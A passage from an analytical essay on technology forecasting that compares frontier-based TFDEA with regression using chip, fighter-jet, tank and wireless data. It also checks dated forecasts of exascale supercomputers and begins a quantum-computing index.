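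The combined series is better for estimating what an AI company could do with the best available chip, while Epoch's separate series is better for judging how fast a given type of circuit improves. Much of the disagreement disappears when speed is measured per dollar. For 32-bit speed per dollar, Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate growth of 31% a year and Epoch AI estimates 30%. Datacenter chips got faster more quickly than other chips, but they also got more expensive. For 16-bit speed per dollar, the estimates still differ, at 41% and 30%.

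Martin Baily and colleagues, who studied AI's effect on productivity, estimated that GPU speed grew by only 23% a year. They included every class of GPU, from mobile to datacenter, and left out Tensor Cores.

Huang's law, named after NVIDIA's chief executive, is at the other extreme. A 2024 version puts the gain at 1,000-fold in eight years, or 138% a year. It compares 16-bit arithmetic on a 2016 chip with 4-bit arithmetic on a 2024 chip. It also counts sparsity, a feature that can double the speed when at least half the numbers are zeros in a suitable pattern. Halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed, so going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of about 4, and sparsity for another 2. The remaining 130-fold gain is 84% a year, over a short period that includes the introduction of Tensor Cores. Designers can't go on shortening numbers for long, since only two halvings remain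 between 4 bits and 1.

### What a single rate does to the forecast

Suppose a manufacturer releases one chip a year, always at the same price and power draw, and that 16-bit speed and bandwidth grow at NVIDIA's rates for all models. After ten years, the newest chip has 127 times the first chip's speed and 7.6 times its bandwidth. The first chip's efficiency score is 7.6, because the newest chip is at least 7.6 times better on both outputs. Every other old chip implies the same annual rate of change, so TFDEA estimates about 23% a year, the growth rate of bandwidth. If the forecaster moves the frontier forward another ten years at that rate, the bandwidth forecast is right but the speed forecast is too low by a factor of 17.

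The date forecast is also badly wrong. On past trends, a planned chip with 127 times the speed and 7.6 times the bandwidth of the newest one should come out in ten years. The newest chip has 1/127 of the planned speed, so the super-efficiency score is 1/127. At 23% a year, the frontier needs 24 years to grow 127-fold, so the forecast is 14 years too late. The error arises because the growth rate comes from the slowest-improving measure, bandwidth, while the required growth comes from the fastest, speed. Separate curves for speed and bandwidth would both give ten years. The error is smaller for chips due sooner, but a chip due in two years would still be forecast to take 4.8 years.

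Real data sets are less extreme because they contain different designs. A chip with high speed relative to its bandwidth may get its score from speed alone, in which case its rate of change is 62% a year, the rate for arithmetic. The average then depends on how many chips of each kind the forecaster collected, even when the technology is the same. If nine in ten overtaken chips have the speed rate and the rest have the bandwidth rate, the average is 58% a year and a 127-fold increase takes 10.6 years. With equal numbers of each, the average is 42% and the same increase takes 13.7 years.

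Growth rates for NVIDIA's hardware depend on which models are counted and what type of memory they use. Bandwidth grew by 22.6% a year across all models and by 29.6% among the fastest ones, which over ten years compounds to 7.6-fold and 13-fold increases. In 2016 NVIDIA began to use high-bandwidth memory, which stacks memory chips close to the processor. One of the first models with it had a bandwidth of 732 gigabytes per second, compared with 333 for the best model with the older type, but it held only 16 gigabytes instead of 32. The size of high-bandwidth memory has since grown by 31.8% a year. The rate for both types together is lower, at 23.4%, because so many models still use the older one.

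Inputs can also distort the rate. With variable returns to scale and power as an input, a chip can't be compared with a mix of chips that uses more power than it does. If every later chip in the data draws more than the 171 watts of NVIDIA's 2007 model, that model stays on the frontier however slow it is and contributes nothing to the rate. With constant returns, the program can scale newer chips down, which avoids this problem, but the measures still grow at different rates. Among the fastest models, 16-bit speed per watt grew by 55.4% a year and bandwidth per watt by 19.4%.

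### Separate rates for segments and measures

Defenders of frontier methods can reply that the single rate is used for convenience and DEA doesn't require it. One alternative, the segmented version of TFDEA, gives each product on the latest frontier a local rate. That rate is an average of the rates of the older products it has overtaken, weighted by the frontier product's share in the mixes that beat them. A planned product then gets an average of the local rates of the frontier products in its own mix. In the earlier example, where compute-heavy chips improved by 41% a year and bandwidth-heavy ones by 19%, a plan for a compute-heavy chip would use 41% instead of the average.

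Lim and Anderson (2014), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by a Segmented Rate of Change in Technology Forecasting*, repeated each test mentioned earlier with successively later cut-off dates. The improvement in their forecasts is good evidence that product families progress at different rates.

Rahimi tried to divide processors by purpose, but plots of every measure against every other showed no clear separation between server and desktop processors, whether the data began in 1998, 2005 or 2008. Rahimi concluded that separate forecasts for the two groups weren't possible. The plots don't justify that conclusion, because two groups can overlap on every measure and still improve at different rates. Estimating a rate for each group and comparing the two would have been a better test. Local rates don't require these labels, because the mixes determine which products belong together.

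Using segments doesn't solve the problem of the single yearly series, though, because all of its chips belong to one family and a local rate still multiplies speed and bandwidth by the same factor. The forecaster needs a separate rate for each measure, which changes the shape of the frontier as well as its position.

In the worked example of TFDEA, chip G has 20 units of compute and 8 of bandwidth, and chip H has 8 and 20. At NVIDIA's rates, bandwidth doubles in 3.41 years, and 16-bit speed grows 5.2-fold in the same time. Applying this growth to both chips gives a new frontier that runs from 104 units of compute and 16 of bandwidth (G) to 42 and 40 (H). Gaining a unit of bandwidth along the old frontier meant giving up one unit of compute, and along the new one it means giving up 2.6. This hybrid method takes the growth rates from separate curves and the combinations from DEA. It handles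 unequal growth, but it assumes that future designers will specialise to the same degree as today's, which can change quickly, as the 64-bit figures show.

Each additional rate also needs data. A single rate can be estimated from all the overtaken products together, but three segments and eight measures require 24 rates, and many products contribute to none of them. The published standard deviation and confidence interval in Rahimi's study imply that only 54 of the 192 processors contributed to the average. Splitting those 54 into three equal groups would widen the interval from ±2.5 to ±4.3 percentage points, if the scatter within each group stayed the same.

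Smaller data sets leave almost no room for separate rates. By the same calculation, Abdulsater and colleagues based their mobile memory rate on 15 products and their computer memory rate on just 4. With four products, the usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small, and the 95% interval should be about 4.6 points either way instead of the 2.8 they report. They had wanted to separate server memory from personal computer memory, which would have left about two products for each rate.

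## Does the frontier method predict better than regression?

TFDEA uses one rate of change for every measure, although hardware measures improve at very different rates. It could still forecast better than regression, which also makes doubtful assumptions. A fair comparison needs a hold-out test of both methods on the same products. Researchers have run such tests on fighter jets, wireless technologies and tanks. The fighter-jet test is the clearest because Inman and colleagues published every forecast.

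### Seven jets after 1960

Inman and colleagues imagine an American defence analyst at the start of 1960. The analyst knows the specifications of seven fighters that the country will need over the next 22 years and has to predict when each will first fly. The four measures are maximum speed, mean flying hours between failures, payload, and the range of missiles that can hit targets beyond the pilot's sight. The regression predicts the date with a linear equation.

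| Jet | First flight | Super-efficiency score | TFDEA forecast | Error (years) | Regression forecast | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-4E | 1967 | 0.586 | 1964.04 | −3.0 | 1959.25 | −7.8 |
| F-14 | 1971 | 0.200 | 1977.02 | +6.0 | 1962.61 | −8.4 |
| F-5E | 1971 | 0.200 | 1978.02 | +7.0 | 1976.31 | +5.3 |
| F-15 | 1972 | 0.300 | 1973.97 | +2.0 | 1967.64 | −4.4 |
| F-16 | 1974 | 0.329 | 1971.81 | −2.2 | 1967.82 | −6.2 |
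| F-18 | 1978 | 0.262 | 1976.36 | −1.6 | 1971.75 | −6.3 |
| F-20 | 1982 | 0.242 | 1977.76 | −4.2 | 1975.10 | −6.9 |

A negative error means the forecast was too early. The average absolute error was 3.7 years for TFDEA and 6.4 years for regression. TFDEA was closer on six of the seven jets, all except the F-5E.

The F-15 shows how TFDEA calculates dates. The best mix of older jets reached 30% of the F-15's level and had an effective date of 1956. The frontier was moving outward by 6.9% a year, so reaching the F-15 would take ln(1/0.3) / ln(1.069), or about 18 years, which gives 1974.

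Regression put every jet except the F-5E in the right order but dated those six between 4.4 and 8.4 years too early. TFDEA ordered the jets less accurately, placing the F-14 after the F-15, F-16 and F-18. But its early and late errors nearly cancelled out, so its forecasts were only 0.6 years too late on average. TFDEA therefore did better because it estimated the overall pace of progress more accurately. The results for these seven jets give little support to its developers' main argument, which is that it handles trade-offs between measures better.

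The F-16 arrived 2.2 years after TFDEA's forecast date, partly because it was behind the frontier when it first flew. The method predicts when the frontier will reach a certain level, so a jet behind the frontier should arrive later than forecast. Lim and colleagues' 2014 reanalysis of the data found that newer fighters beat the F-16 by 7.5% on every measure in 1974. At 6.9% progress a year, that gap is about 1.1 years, which accounts for half the error.

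### How strong the evidence is

Inman and colleagues tested whether chance could explain TFDEA's lead, but they published two sets of p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two methods were equally accurate.) Their text gives 7% for absolute errors and 13.7% for squared errors, and their table gives 0.85% and 1.3%. The forecasts themselves show which is right. Regression's absolute error minus TFDEA's is 4.8, 2.4, −1.7, 2.4, 4.0, 4.6 and 2.7 years for the seven jets. The mean is 2.73 and the standard deviation 2.21, so

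t = 2.73 / (2.21 / √7) = 3.27,

and the one-sided p-value is 0.85%, as in the table.

The larger p-values were carried over from the 2005 conference version of the study. Inman and colleagues used the earlier variant of TFDEA in that version, which gives dates in whole years. Its mean error was 4.4 years, and it was more accurate than regression for five of the seven jets. The two variants' dates differ by 3.3 years on average, more than the 2.7-year gap between TFDEA and regression in the later paper. For the F-14, the earlier variant gives 1968 and the later one gives 1977.

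Even the correct p-value exaggerates the evidence, because the test assumes the seven results are independent. All seven TFDEA forecasts use the same rate of change, which is the average of only six numbers between 2.6% and 12.4%. Its standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. If the rate had been one standard error lower, at 5.3%, TFDEA's mean error would have been 6.3 years, almost the same as regression's. If it had been one standard error higher, the mean error would have been 4.1 years. A forecaster wants to know which method will do better on other products. Inman and colleagues argue that the results are compelling because they cover the full population of fighter jets instead of a sample, but that would matter only if the aim were to describe those seven jets.

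Inman and colleagues also misdescribe the data behind the regression. They say they fitted it to 19 jets that flew before 1960, but Lim and colleagues list only 12 early jets, plus the seven later ones. The published fit statistics (an R² of 0.943 and a standard error of 3.18 years) confirm Lim and colleagues' count. Those statistics imply that the squared deviations of the flight dates from their average add up to about 2,492. The 19 jets from 1944 to 1982 produce that total, but 19 jets that all flew between 1944 and 1959 couldn't produce even half of it.

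The published equation, including its value of 6.9 years of progress per Mach number, therefore describes all 19 jets, not just the early ones. The forecasts can't have come from it, because their squared errors on the seven later jets add up to 302, while the equation's squared errors on all 19 add up to only 141. Most likely, Inman and colleagues made the forecasts with a separate equation fitted to the 12 early jets and printed the wrong one. If so, the test was fair, but five numbers had to be estimated from 12 aircraft, so regression could be expected to do poorly.

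A crude guess of 1971 for all seven jets, made without using their specifications, would have missed by an average of 3.7 years, the same as TFDEA. That year is the midpoint of the 22 years in which the imaginary analyst knows the jets will arrive. The guess relies on hindsight that neither method had, because the 22 years end with the F-20's first flight. But it shows that an error of 3.7 years is easy to get when all the correct dates lie within 15 years of each other.

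Hindsight also helped both methods. The specifications are those of the jets that flew, whereas an analyst in 1960 would have had plans that later changed. Martino had also chosen the four measures from 17 candidates using data that included the later jets. He did this partly with stepwise regression, which adds or drops variables according to how well they fit. His choice of measures probably favoured regression more than TFDEA, so it doesn't explain TFDEA's win. However, Inman and Anderson had developed TFDEA themselves and chose which variant of it to publish.

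### Databases, wireless standards and tanks

Inman also compared the two methods on the database systems described earlier and concluded that TFDEA gave a more accurate picture of the state of the art than basic regression. Inman and Anderson report success rates for two versions of TFDEA, without a regression alongside them:

| Result in 1,265 cases | Output-oriented version | Version labelled "IO-OO" |
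|---|---|---|
| Within the predicted range | 42.8% | 63.0% |
| Only one limit of the range correct | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| State of the art not predicted | 20.8% | 0% |

Nearly all of the second version's advantage comes from cases where the first failed to predict the state of the art. The share of cases with only one correct limit hardly changed. Whether a 63% success rate is good depends on how wide the ranges are and how often a regression with equally wide ranges would succeed.

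Inman and Anderson also applied the method to eight systems that manufacturers had scheduled for 2004. They labelled six of them "low", which appears to mean that the frontier would already have passed them by their release. One Hewlett-Packard system was on target. The eighth system, a cluster with a score between 0.82 and 0.89, was a "risk" because it needed more progress than the trend allowed. A manager may find such a warning more useful than a date, and it requires a less precise forecast.

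*Forecast of Wireless Communication Technology* (Lim, Anderson and Kim, 2012) used technologies introduced up to 2001 to predict the dates of those introduced from 2001 to 2011. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting*, a systematic review by Tsai, Berleant and colleagues (2023), reports that TFDEA had a lower mean absolute error than linear regression. But the held-out group contained only four technologies. If the two methods were equally good, TFDEA would still be closer on all four about 6% of the time.

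The result also depends on which regression TFDEA is compared with. Patino, Kim and Daim (2010), in *Forecasting wireless communication technologies*, compared several regressions for the same industry and found that a quadratic one reduced the forecast error of previous approaches. In a quadratic regression, an extra unit of a measure can correspond to more or fewer years when the measure is already high. The fighter-jet test has the same limitation because it compares TFDEA only with a straight-line equation in the raw measures.

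Cho and Anderson (2017), in *Forecasting MBT Technologies Using DEA and LR*, found the opposite for main battle tanks, the heavily armoured tanks at the centre of most armies. According to Tsai and colleagues, Cho and Anderson fitted both methods to 27 tanks from 1941 to 1978 and predicted the dates of 11 tanks from 1980 to 1994. The best forecasts came from a linear regression on gun, horsepower, battle weight and crew size, with a mean absolute error of 3.3 years. If the 11 tanks were spread evenly over those years, guessing 1987 for all of them would give an error of about 3.8 years, so the regression's forecasts were not very good either.

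| Products | Used for fitting | Held out | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter jets | 12 | 7 | TFDEA |
| Wireless technologies | 19 | 4 | TFDEA |
| Main battle tanks | 27 | 11 | Regression |

TFDEA predicted better than regression in two of the three tests, but those two together had 11 held-out products, the same number as the tank test, where regression did better. Anderson, one of TFDEA's inventors, co-wrote all three studies, which makes the tank result more credible because he had no obvious reason to favor regression. The tank test also had the most data for fitting, which would be expected to help regression because it has to estimate several coefficients, but three tests are too few to establish a pattern.

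Few studies come from outside the group. Lim and colleagues describe a 2009 dissertation by Cole at the Georgia Institute of Technology, which compared TFDEA, a flat trade-off surface and Danner's growth model on batteries. Cole found TFDEA the least biased of the three. That agrees with the fighter-jet test, where regression's main fault was also bias. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 hold-out studies of many forecasting methods and technologies, and note that no method is generally accepted as the best.

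### When several mixes fit equally well

A planned product has only one score, but more than one mix of older products may produce it. If one measure determines the score and several old jets share the highest level on it, the program can choose any of them. The choice changes the effective date, and therefore the forecast, but not the score. For example, a mix dated 1953 and one dated 1956 both reach a fifth of the F-14's level, but the first gives a forecast of 1977.0 and the second 1980.0. The F-5E has the same problem, with forecasts of 1978.0 and 1980.0.

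Lim and colleagues ran the fighter-jet data through three common linear programming solvers. Without a rule for choosing between equally good mixes, one solver gave a mean error of 4.0 years and the other two gave 3.9, though all three results were valid.

Their repair is a second step of optimization. The forecaster holds all the scores fixed and then picks the mixes with the earliest effective dates, or alternatively those with the latest. Either rule makes the result the same on any software:

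| Mean absolute error | Earliest dates | Latest dates | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven fighter jets | 3.7 years | 4.4 years | 3.9 to 4.0 years |
| Four airliners | 5.2 years | 6.3 years | 5.6 to 6.3 years |

The 2006 fighter-jet forecasts match the earliest dates. With the latest dates, regression is closer on the F-14 as well as the F-5E, and the p-value for absolute errors rises from 0.85% to 7%, coincidentally the same as in the 2005 version. TFDEA still has the smaller average error, but the statistical evidence for its advantage depends on how the software breaks ties.

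Earliest dates did better in both data sets, but Lim and colleagues rightly decline to recommend them on the basis of two cases. An earlier effective date always makes the forecast earlier. For a planned product, it makes the starting point earlier. For an old product, it shortens the time that newer ones took to overtake it, which raises the rate of change. The forecasts for the F-14, the F-5E and three of the four airliners were too late, so earlier dates were bound to help. Where forecasts are generally too early, as they were for most of the display panels discussed earlier, the latest dates could do better. Forecasters therefore need to choose the rule before they see the results, or at least report the results of both rules.

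### When the program has no solution

The frontier method cannot forecast some planned products, such as the $100,000 database system described earlier, because they use less of an input than any existing product. Iamratanakul, Anderson and Inman (2005), in *Measuring the Changing Capabilities of Computer Display Projectors Using TFDEA*, encountered this problem with projectors and discussed ways to handle it. The problem can't occur in the fighter-jet model, because every jet has the same input of 1.

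One fix is to assume constant returns to scale, so that the program can scale down existing products. In the database example, it can scale down the $201,717 Compaq ML570 to $100,000 and 10,017 transactions per minute. This gives a score, but it assumes that a server with half the performance would cost half as much. It also changes the scores of all the other products, including those that already had a solution.

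*Technology Forecasting Using DEA in the Presence of Infeasibility* proposes a more limited repair, a modified score that equals the original score wherever the original program has a solution. In a new analysis of display panels, the modified score gave reasonable forecasts for panels that previously had none.

This matters for computer hardware because the products missing from a hold-out test are often the interesting ones, such as a chip that uses less power than any before it. The test's average error doesn't measure how well the method predicts those products.

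### Which measures to include

The F-5E was the only jet for which regression predicted better, though both methods gave a date years too late. The jet had a very short range of 120 miles, but range was not one of the four measures. Inman and colleagues suggest that including more measures in TFDEA might help detect this kind of problem.

But adding range would have left the F-5E's score at 0.2. The score is the largest multiple of the F-5E's outputs that a mix of older jets can match on every measure. The older jets all flew further than the F-5E, so any mix that reaches a fifth of its level on the other measures also exceeds a fifth of its range, and the program would give range a weight of zero. The forecast could change only if the extra measure altered the average rate of change. In a regression, by contrast, a positive coefficient on range would have made the F-5E's predicted date earlier.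 TFDEA compares a planned product on its strengths, so adding a measure on which the product is weak may have no effect.

Extra measures also make the rate of change harder to estimate. Suppose a new jet has an 80% chance of beating an old one on any given measure, independently of the others. Its chance of winning on all of four measures is 41%, but on all of 17 it is only about 2%. Mixes of new jets make overtaking easier than this calculation suggests, but extra measures still make it less likely. With just four measures, half of the 12 early jets were still on the frontier in 1960. With all 17, there might have been no overtaken jets from which to calculate a rate.

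Airliners show how much a poor choice of measures can matter. Lim and colleagues reanalysed an earlier study with five outputs: range, passenger capacity, fuel efficiency per passenger, maximum speed and cruising speed. By this standard, the best mix of airliners in 2007 was only 1% better than the Boeing 747-100 of 1969, probably because airliners have hardly become faster, so no mix could beat the old 747 by much on all five outputs at once. The average rate of change was about 0.2% a year. At that rate, an error of 1% in a planned airliner's score moves its forecast by nearly five years. The Boeing 787-9 scored 0.956, and its forecast under the earliest-date rule was 2022, but its release date in the data was 2013.

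Such a low rate is also sensitive to which aircraft are included. Adding the Boeing 777-200ER, which Lim and colleagues left out because of its negative rate, would lower the average from 0.21% to 0.12% a year and move the 787-9's forecast from 2022 to about 2038.

The measures that matter can also change. Inman and colleagues point out that a model of fighters after 1982 would need a measure of stealth (how hard the aircraft is to detect by radar) and should put less emphasis on dogfights. An analyst in 1960 had no reason to include stealth. Regression has the same problem, and changing how the frontier is drawn can't solve it.

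### Limits on the weights

If a forecaster wants a weakness to count, TFDEA needs limits on the weights that the program may choose, as Lim and Anderson proposed.

In the earlier example, chip G has 20 units of compute and 8 of bandwidth, and chip H has 8 and 20. A planned chip with 28 units of compute but only 1 of bandwidth scores 0.71 with free weights, so its forecast is the end of 2022. If a unit of bandwidth must count for at least half as much as a unit of compute, the planned chip is worth 28 + 0.5 = 28.5 and chip G is worth 20 + 4 = 24. The score rises to 24/28.5, or 0.84, and the forecast moves to the middle of 2022, because a chip with so little bandwidth is less of an advance. A limit that forced range to count would likewise have made the F-5E's forecast earlier, as it needed to be.

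The limits are hard to choose. Inman and colleagues suggest starting from the weights in Martino's scoring model, but they had excluded that model from their test because its experts had the benefit of hindsight, and limits based on the same weights would reintroduce that hindsight. This is less of a problem in a real forecast, where experts can give their current views without knowing the outcome. The limits also make the method less flexible, because limits that were sensible when the forecaster set them may become wrong if designers' priorities change.

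### The constant rate of change

The most direct criticism from outside the group is of TFDEA's constant rate of change, which is estimated from past data. Durmuşoğlu and Dereli (2011), in *On the technology forecasting using data envelopment analysis (TFDEA)*, accept that TFDEA had outperformed other methods in comparisons up to then, before the tank study. But they call the constant rate its fundamental handicap because, they argue, technology doesn't progress at a constant rate, so long-range forecasts may fail. Their version fits a cubic curve to the rate, letting it vary over time, and they report promising results for CDMA, a technology for mobile phone networks.

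The criticism is fair, but a varying rate can easily make forecasts worse. The rates of the six overtaken fighter jets rise with their release dates, from 4.0% a year for the F-80 of 1944 to 11.4% for the F-100 of 1953. A straight line fitted to the six rates reaches about 17% by 1960. If the analyst had used 17% for all seven later jets, every forecast would have been too early, and the mean error would have been about ten years instead of 3.7. A cubic curve could produce even larger errors, because it has four coefficients to estimate from the same six rates. The rates that would have dated the seven jets correctly lie between 5% and 10%, and the plain average of 6.9% is near the middle of that range.

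Dividing products into groups is a more cautious way to relax the assumption. Yoon, Charoensupyan and colleagues (2013), in *Technology Forecasting of Digital Single-Lens Reflex Camera Market*, found that separate TFDEA forecasts for each market segment had a lower mean error than one forecast for all cameras. This agrees with Lim and Anderson's finding for local rates. Both methods still use an average past rate, but they take it from products more like the planned one, so they don't have to predict how the rate will change.

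For graphics chips, Lim and colleagues mention a 2013 study by Shin at Hanyang University that combines TFDEA with a growth curve to account for how mature each measure is. This goes further than separate rates for product groups, because a measure close to its limit can slow down while others keep improving. It also requires the forecaster to judge where each measure is on its curve, and a wrong judgement could reduce accuracy more than the constant rate does.

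## Two dated forecasts and what happened: exascale and quantum computers

In a hold-out test, the forecaster can already know the answer, and the fighter-jet and display studies showed how that knowledge can influence the result. A forecast published before the event avoids this problem. Two such forecasts combined several hardware measures and gave dates that can now be checked, at least in part. One used TFDEA to predict when the first exascale supercomputer, a machine that performs 10^18 operations per second, would appear. The other combined two measures in an index to predict when quantum computers would reach certain milestones.

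### Three routes to an exaflop

Since 1993, the TOP500 project has ranked the world's fastest computers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a benchmark that solves a large system of linear equations. Speeds are in flops, or floating-point operations per second. A petaflop is 10^15 flops and an exaflop is 10^18. In November 2013, TOP500 (2013) put China's Tianhe-2 first with 33.86 petaflops, so an exaflop was about 30 times the record.

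Lim, Anderson and Shott (2014), in *Technological Forecasting of Supercomputer Development*, used data up to that list to forecast when three kinds of machine would reach exascale. Hybrid machines add accelerators, such as graphics chips, to ordinary processors. Manycore machines use processors with many simple cores, and multicore machines use processors with fewer, more powerful ones. The forecast considered energy efficiency and parallelism as well as speed, and used a separate rate of change for each design. It predicted that hybrid machines would reach exascale first, in early 2021, followed by manycore machines in 2022 and multicore machines only around 2031.

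Energy efficiency mattered because the US Department of Energy, which pays for many of the largest American supercomputers, wanted to limit an exascale machine to about 20 megawatts. *Technical Challenges of Exascale Computing* (2013), by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, describes this as a typical load for a large modern data centre. Reaching an exaflop on 20 megawatts requires 50 gigaflops (billion flops) per watt. Titan, the second-fastest machine in November 2013 and one of the most efficient on the list, achieved 2.14, so efficiency had to rise 23-fold. The TFDEA estimates implied that meeting the power limit could delay an exascale machine by up to four years compared with the existing trend in speed.

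### What the speed curve predicted

A single-curve forecast needs only the fastest machine on each list. The record rose from 124 gigaflops in November 1993 to 33.86 petaflops in November 2013, a 273,000-fold increase in 20 years, so the growth rate g is 0.626, or 87% a year. At that rate, the further 29.5-fold increase to an exaflop would take ln(29.5) / 0.626 = 5.4 years, which puts the forecast at spring 2019. Tianhe-2, the record holder in November 2013, had already set that record in June, and counting from then moves the forecast to autumn 2018.

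*Exascale by 2018* (Olds, 2012) made a similar calculation and found that the prediction then circulating, of an exaflop by 2018, required growth of about 115% a year. The fastest machines had improved by 87.5% a year between the first gigaflop and the first teraflop (10^12 flops), and by 78% a year between the first teraflop and the first petaflop. Olds projected from these rates that the first exaflop would come in mid-2019 or late 2020, although 78% a year actually gives the end of 2019. Only the growth rate of the latest three years, 116% a year, supported the 2018 date. Olds bet on an exaflop before the end of 2020, but noted that the calculation ignored the problems of powering and cooling such a machine.

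JASON noted that the past trend implied a date of 2017 for exascale, but judged from the engineering that a machine within the power limit would take 6 to 10 years. In Harrod (2012), a set of Department of Energy slides, the date is "2020+".

| Forecast | Basis | First exaflop |
|---|---|---|
| JASON, past trend | Speed | 2017 |
| Single curve to November 2013 | Speed | Late 2018 or spring 2019 |
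| Olds | Speed | Mid-2019 or late 2020 |
| JASON, judgement | Engineering, with a power limit | 2019 to 2023 |
| Lim and colleagues, hybrid | TFDEA | Early 2021 |
| Lim and colleagues, manycore | TFDEA | 2022 |
| Lim and colleagues, multicore | TFDEA | About 2031 |

### Frontier and the unlisted Chinese machines

The first exascale machine on the list was Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. TOP500's *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling* (2022) gives its speed as 1.102 exaflops on 30 May 2022. Frontier is a hybrid, and the forecast for that design was early 2021, about 15 months too early. Frontier's date falls within the range from early 2021 to late 2022, but that range is the spread between two designs, not a margin of error. The speed curve was 3.1 to 3.7 years too early.

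The date of the event is a little uncertain. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2022), Oak Ridge was still integrating and testing Frontier when it entered the list. China may also have reached exascale first. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Powered Frontier Supercomputer Breaks the Exascale Barrier, Now Fastest in the World* reports that China had kept its exascale systems off the list because of political tensions with the United States. The public evidence for them was an entry for the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for scientific computing, and some people doubted that they were true exascale machines. If they reached an exaflop in 2021, as reported, the hybrid forecast was off by less than a year and the speed curve by two or three years.

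The speed curve's miss was fairly ordinary for a forecast of this kind. Farmer and Lafond's rule of thumb gives a volatility of about 0.5 for something that improves this fast. With 20 yearly changes and a horizon of 5.4 years, their formulas give a typical error of 2.2 years, or 2.9 with the correction for autocorrelation. A forecaster who put that margin around spring 2019 would have considered 2022 quite possible.

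There were also early signs that the curve was too steep. In the year after the cut-off, the combined speed of all 500 machines rose only 24%, from 250 to 309 petaflops, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2014) remarks on the slowdown. The next record came in June 2016, when China's Sunway TaihuLight reached 93 petaflops (Courtland, 2016). The curve gives 170 petaflops for that month. Updating the forecast then would have shown that progress was about a year behind schedule.

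### How much of the delay came from power

Growth in speed is the sum of growth in power draw and growth in speed per watt, much as Moore's trend was the sum of its three factors. ASCI Red, the first teraflop machine, ran at about 1.3 teraflops on 0.85 megawatts in 1997. Tianhe-2 drew 17.6 megawatts in 2013, and Frontier drew about 21 megawatts in 2022, calculated from its published efficiency of 52.23 gigaflops per watt.

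| Period | Growth in speed per year | Growth in power draw per year | Growth in speed per watt per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 to 2013 | 89% | 21% | 56% |
| 2013 to 2022 | 50% | 2% | 47% |

Between 1997 and 2013, the record grew partly because the power draw of the fastest machine rose about 20-fold. After that, power draw could hardly rise if the machine was to stay near 20 megawatts. Measured in continuous growth rates, power accounts for about three quarters of the slowdown in the record's growth, while efficiency improved almost as fast as before. Three machines are too few for exact percentages, but the change in power draw is too large to be explained by the choice of machines in the table.

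In IEEE Spectrum in 2011, the leader of a study group for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency had already warned that the "power wall" would keep supercomputers from advancing nearly as fast as they had before.

A forecaster could have matched TFDEA with a single curve for energy efficiency. Tianhe-2 achieved 1.92 gigaflops per watt, so the target of 50 required a 26-fold improvement. Efficiency rose 56% a year from 1997 to 2013, and at that rate the improvement would take 7.3 years, until early 2021, the same as the TFDEA date for hybrids. TFDEA did better than the speed curve here mainly because it included power, and there is little sign that drawing a frontier improved the forecast further.

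The close match is partly luck, since the predicted date depends on the starting point. Koomey found in *Our analysis of supercomputer efficiency over time* that the efficiency data became reliable only around 2009 and that the top machine's efficiency has doubled every 2.1 years since then. At that pace, efficiency would reach 23 times Titan's in mid-2023, though this calculation uses some hindsight because Koomey's data continue past 2013. Both efficiency curves still come closer to Frontier's date than the speed curve does.

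The power limit was also set by budget, not physics. According to a table in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), Japan's Fugaku held the record from 2020 with 415 petaflops on 28 megawatts. Scaling it to an exaflop would have taken about 68 megawatts and 2.4 times as much hardware. Someone willing to pay for that could perhaps have had an exascale machine in 2020. At 56% growth a year, doubling the permitted power moves the forecast date about a year and a half earlier.

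### Public money and the other measures

Governments influenced the date as well as the power limit. The Department of Energy had an exascale initiative aimed at 2020, and JASON advised it to drop the date and invest in memory, energy efficiency and reliability instead. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists five exascale machines, of which three are at Department of Energy laboratories, one belongs to a European public programme and one belongs to a Chinese national centre. Forecasting such machines partly means forecasting government spending, which is not among the measures in a TFDEA model. The official target may also have helped make the forecast come true, since it gave designers the same speed and power goals that the forecasters used.

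A success on one machine is therefore weak evidence for the method. JASON's range of 2019 to 2023 also contained the right year, and it came from engineering judgement, without estimating a frontier. The hybrid forecast also named Cray as the likely builder and Intel as the likely processor supplier. It was right about Cray, but Frontier's processors came from AMD.

The multicore forecast looks worse, but it's hard to mark right or wrong because the three categories from 2013 no longer separate the designs cleanly. China's LineShine entered the list in June 2026 at 2.198 exaflops without separate accelerators. At its efficiency, one exaflop would take 19 megawatts, within the original limit. If LineShine counts as multicore, the forecast of 2031 was about five years too late. But each of its processors has 304 cores, which is closer to the manycore category, and Dongarra describes matrix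 units inside the cores that do the kind of work accelerators do in a hybrid.

Memory fell well short of what planners had wanted. JASON's table of exascale requirements lists 50 petabytes of memory along with an exaflop of speed. Dongarra gives Frontier 9.6 petabytes and LineShine about 13. A machine that met the full memory specification would not have existed by the end of 2026. JASON had warned that an exaflop machine was feasible within the power limit but would have too little memory and bandwidth for many of the department's applications.

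Work that depends on moving data shows the same imbalance. "Exascale" describes only one measure, the easiest to improve, and the machines score much lower on HPCG, a benchmark closer to many real scientific programs than Linpack is. Frontier reaches 14.05 petaflops on HPCG, the older Fugaku reaches 16, and even LineShine reaches only 22, about 2% of an exaflop.

The speed curve has become much less accurate since Frontier. It gives about 116 exaflops for November 2026, but TOP500 (2026) still has LineShine first with 2.198, less than a fiftieth of that. Some of the gap arises because not every owner submits machines to the list. The Express Tribune (2026) quotes Jimmy Goodrich, of the University of California's Institute for Global Conflict and Cooperation, who thinks LineShine would not make the top five if the largest cloud companies took part. Although the list covers public scientific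 machines well, it is a poor record of the most computing power anyone owns.

### One index for quantum computers

Quantum computers store information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and could solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot practically solve. For example, they could factor very large numbers, which would break RSA-2048, a widely used form of encryption. The main obstacle is noise, which limited the best machines of 2020 to about 1,000 operations before an error was likely. Error correction addresses this by spreading each unit of information over many physical qubits, which together act as one reliable "logical" qubit.

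Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, combined two measures, the number of physical qubits and the error rate of operations on pairs of qubits. Their index, the number of generalized logical qubits, estimates how many logical qubits a machine could support. It is

index = N / (4 · ln(√10 · p / q) / ln(0.01 / p) + 1)²,

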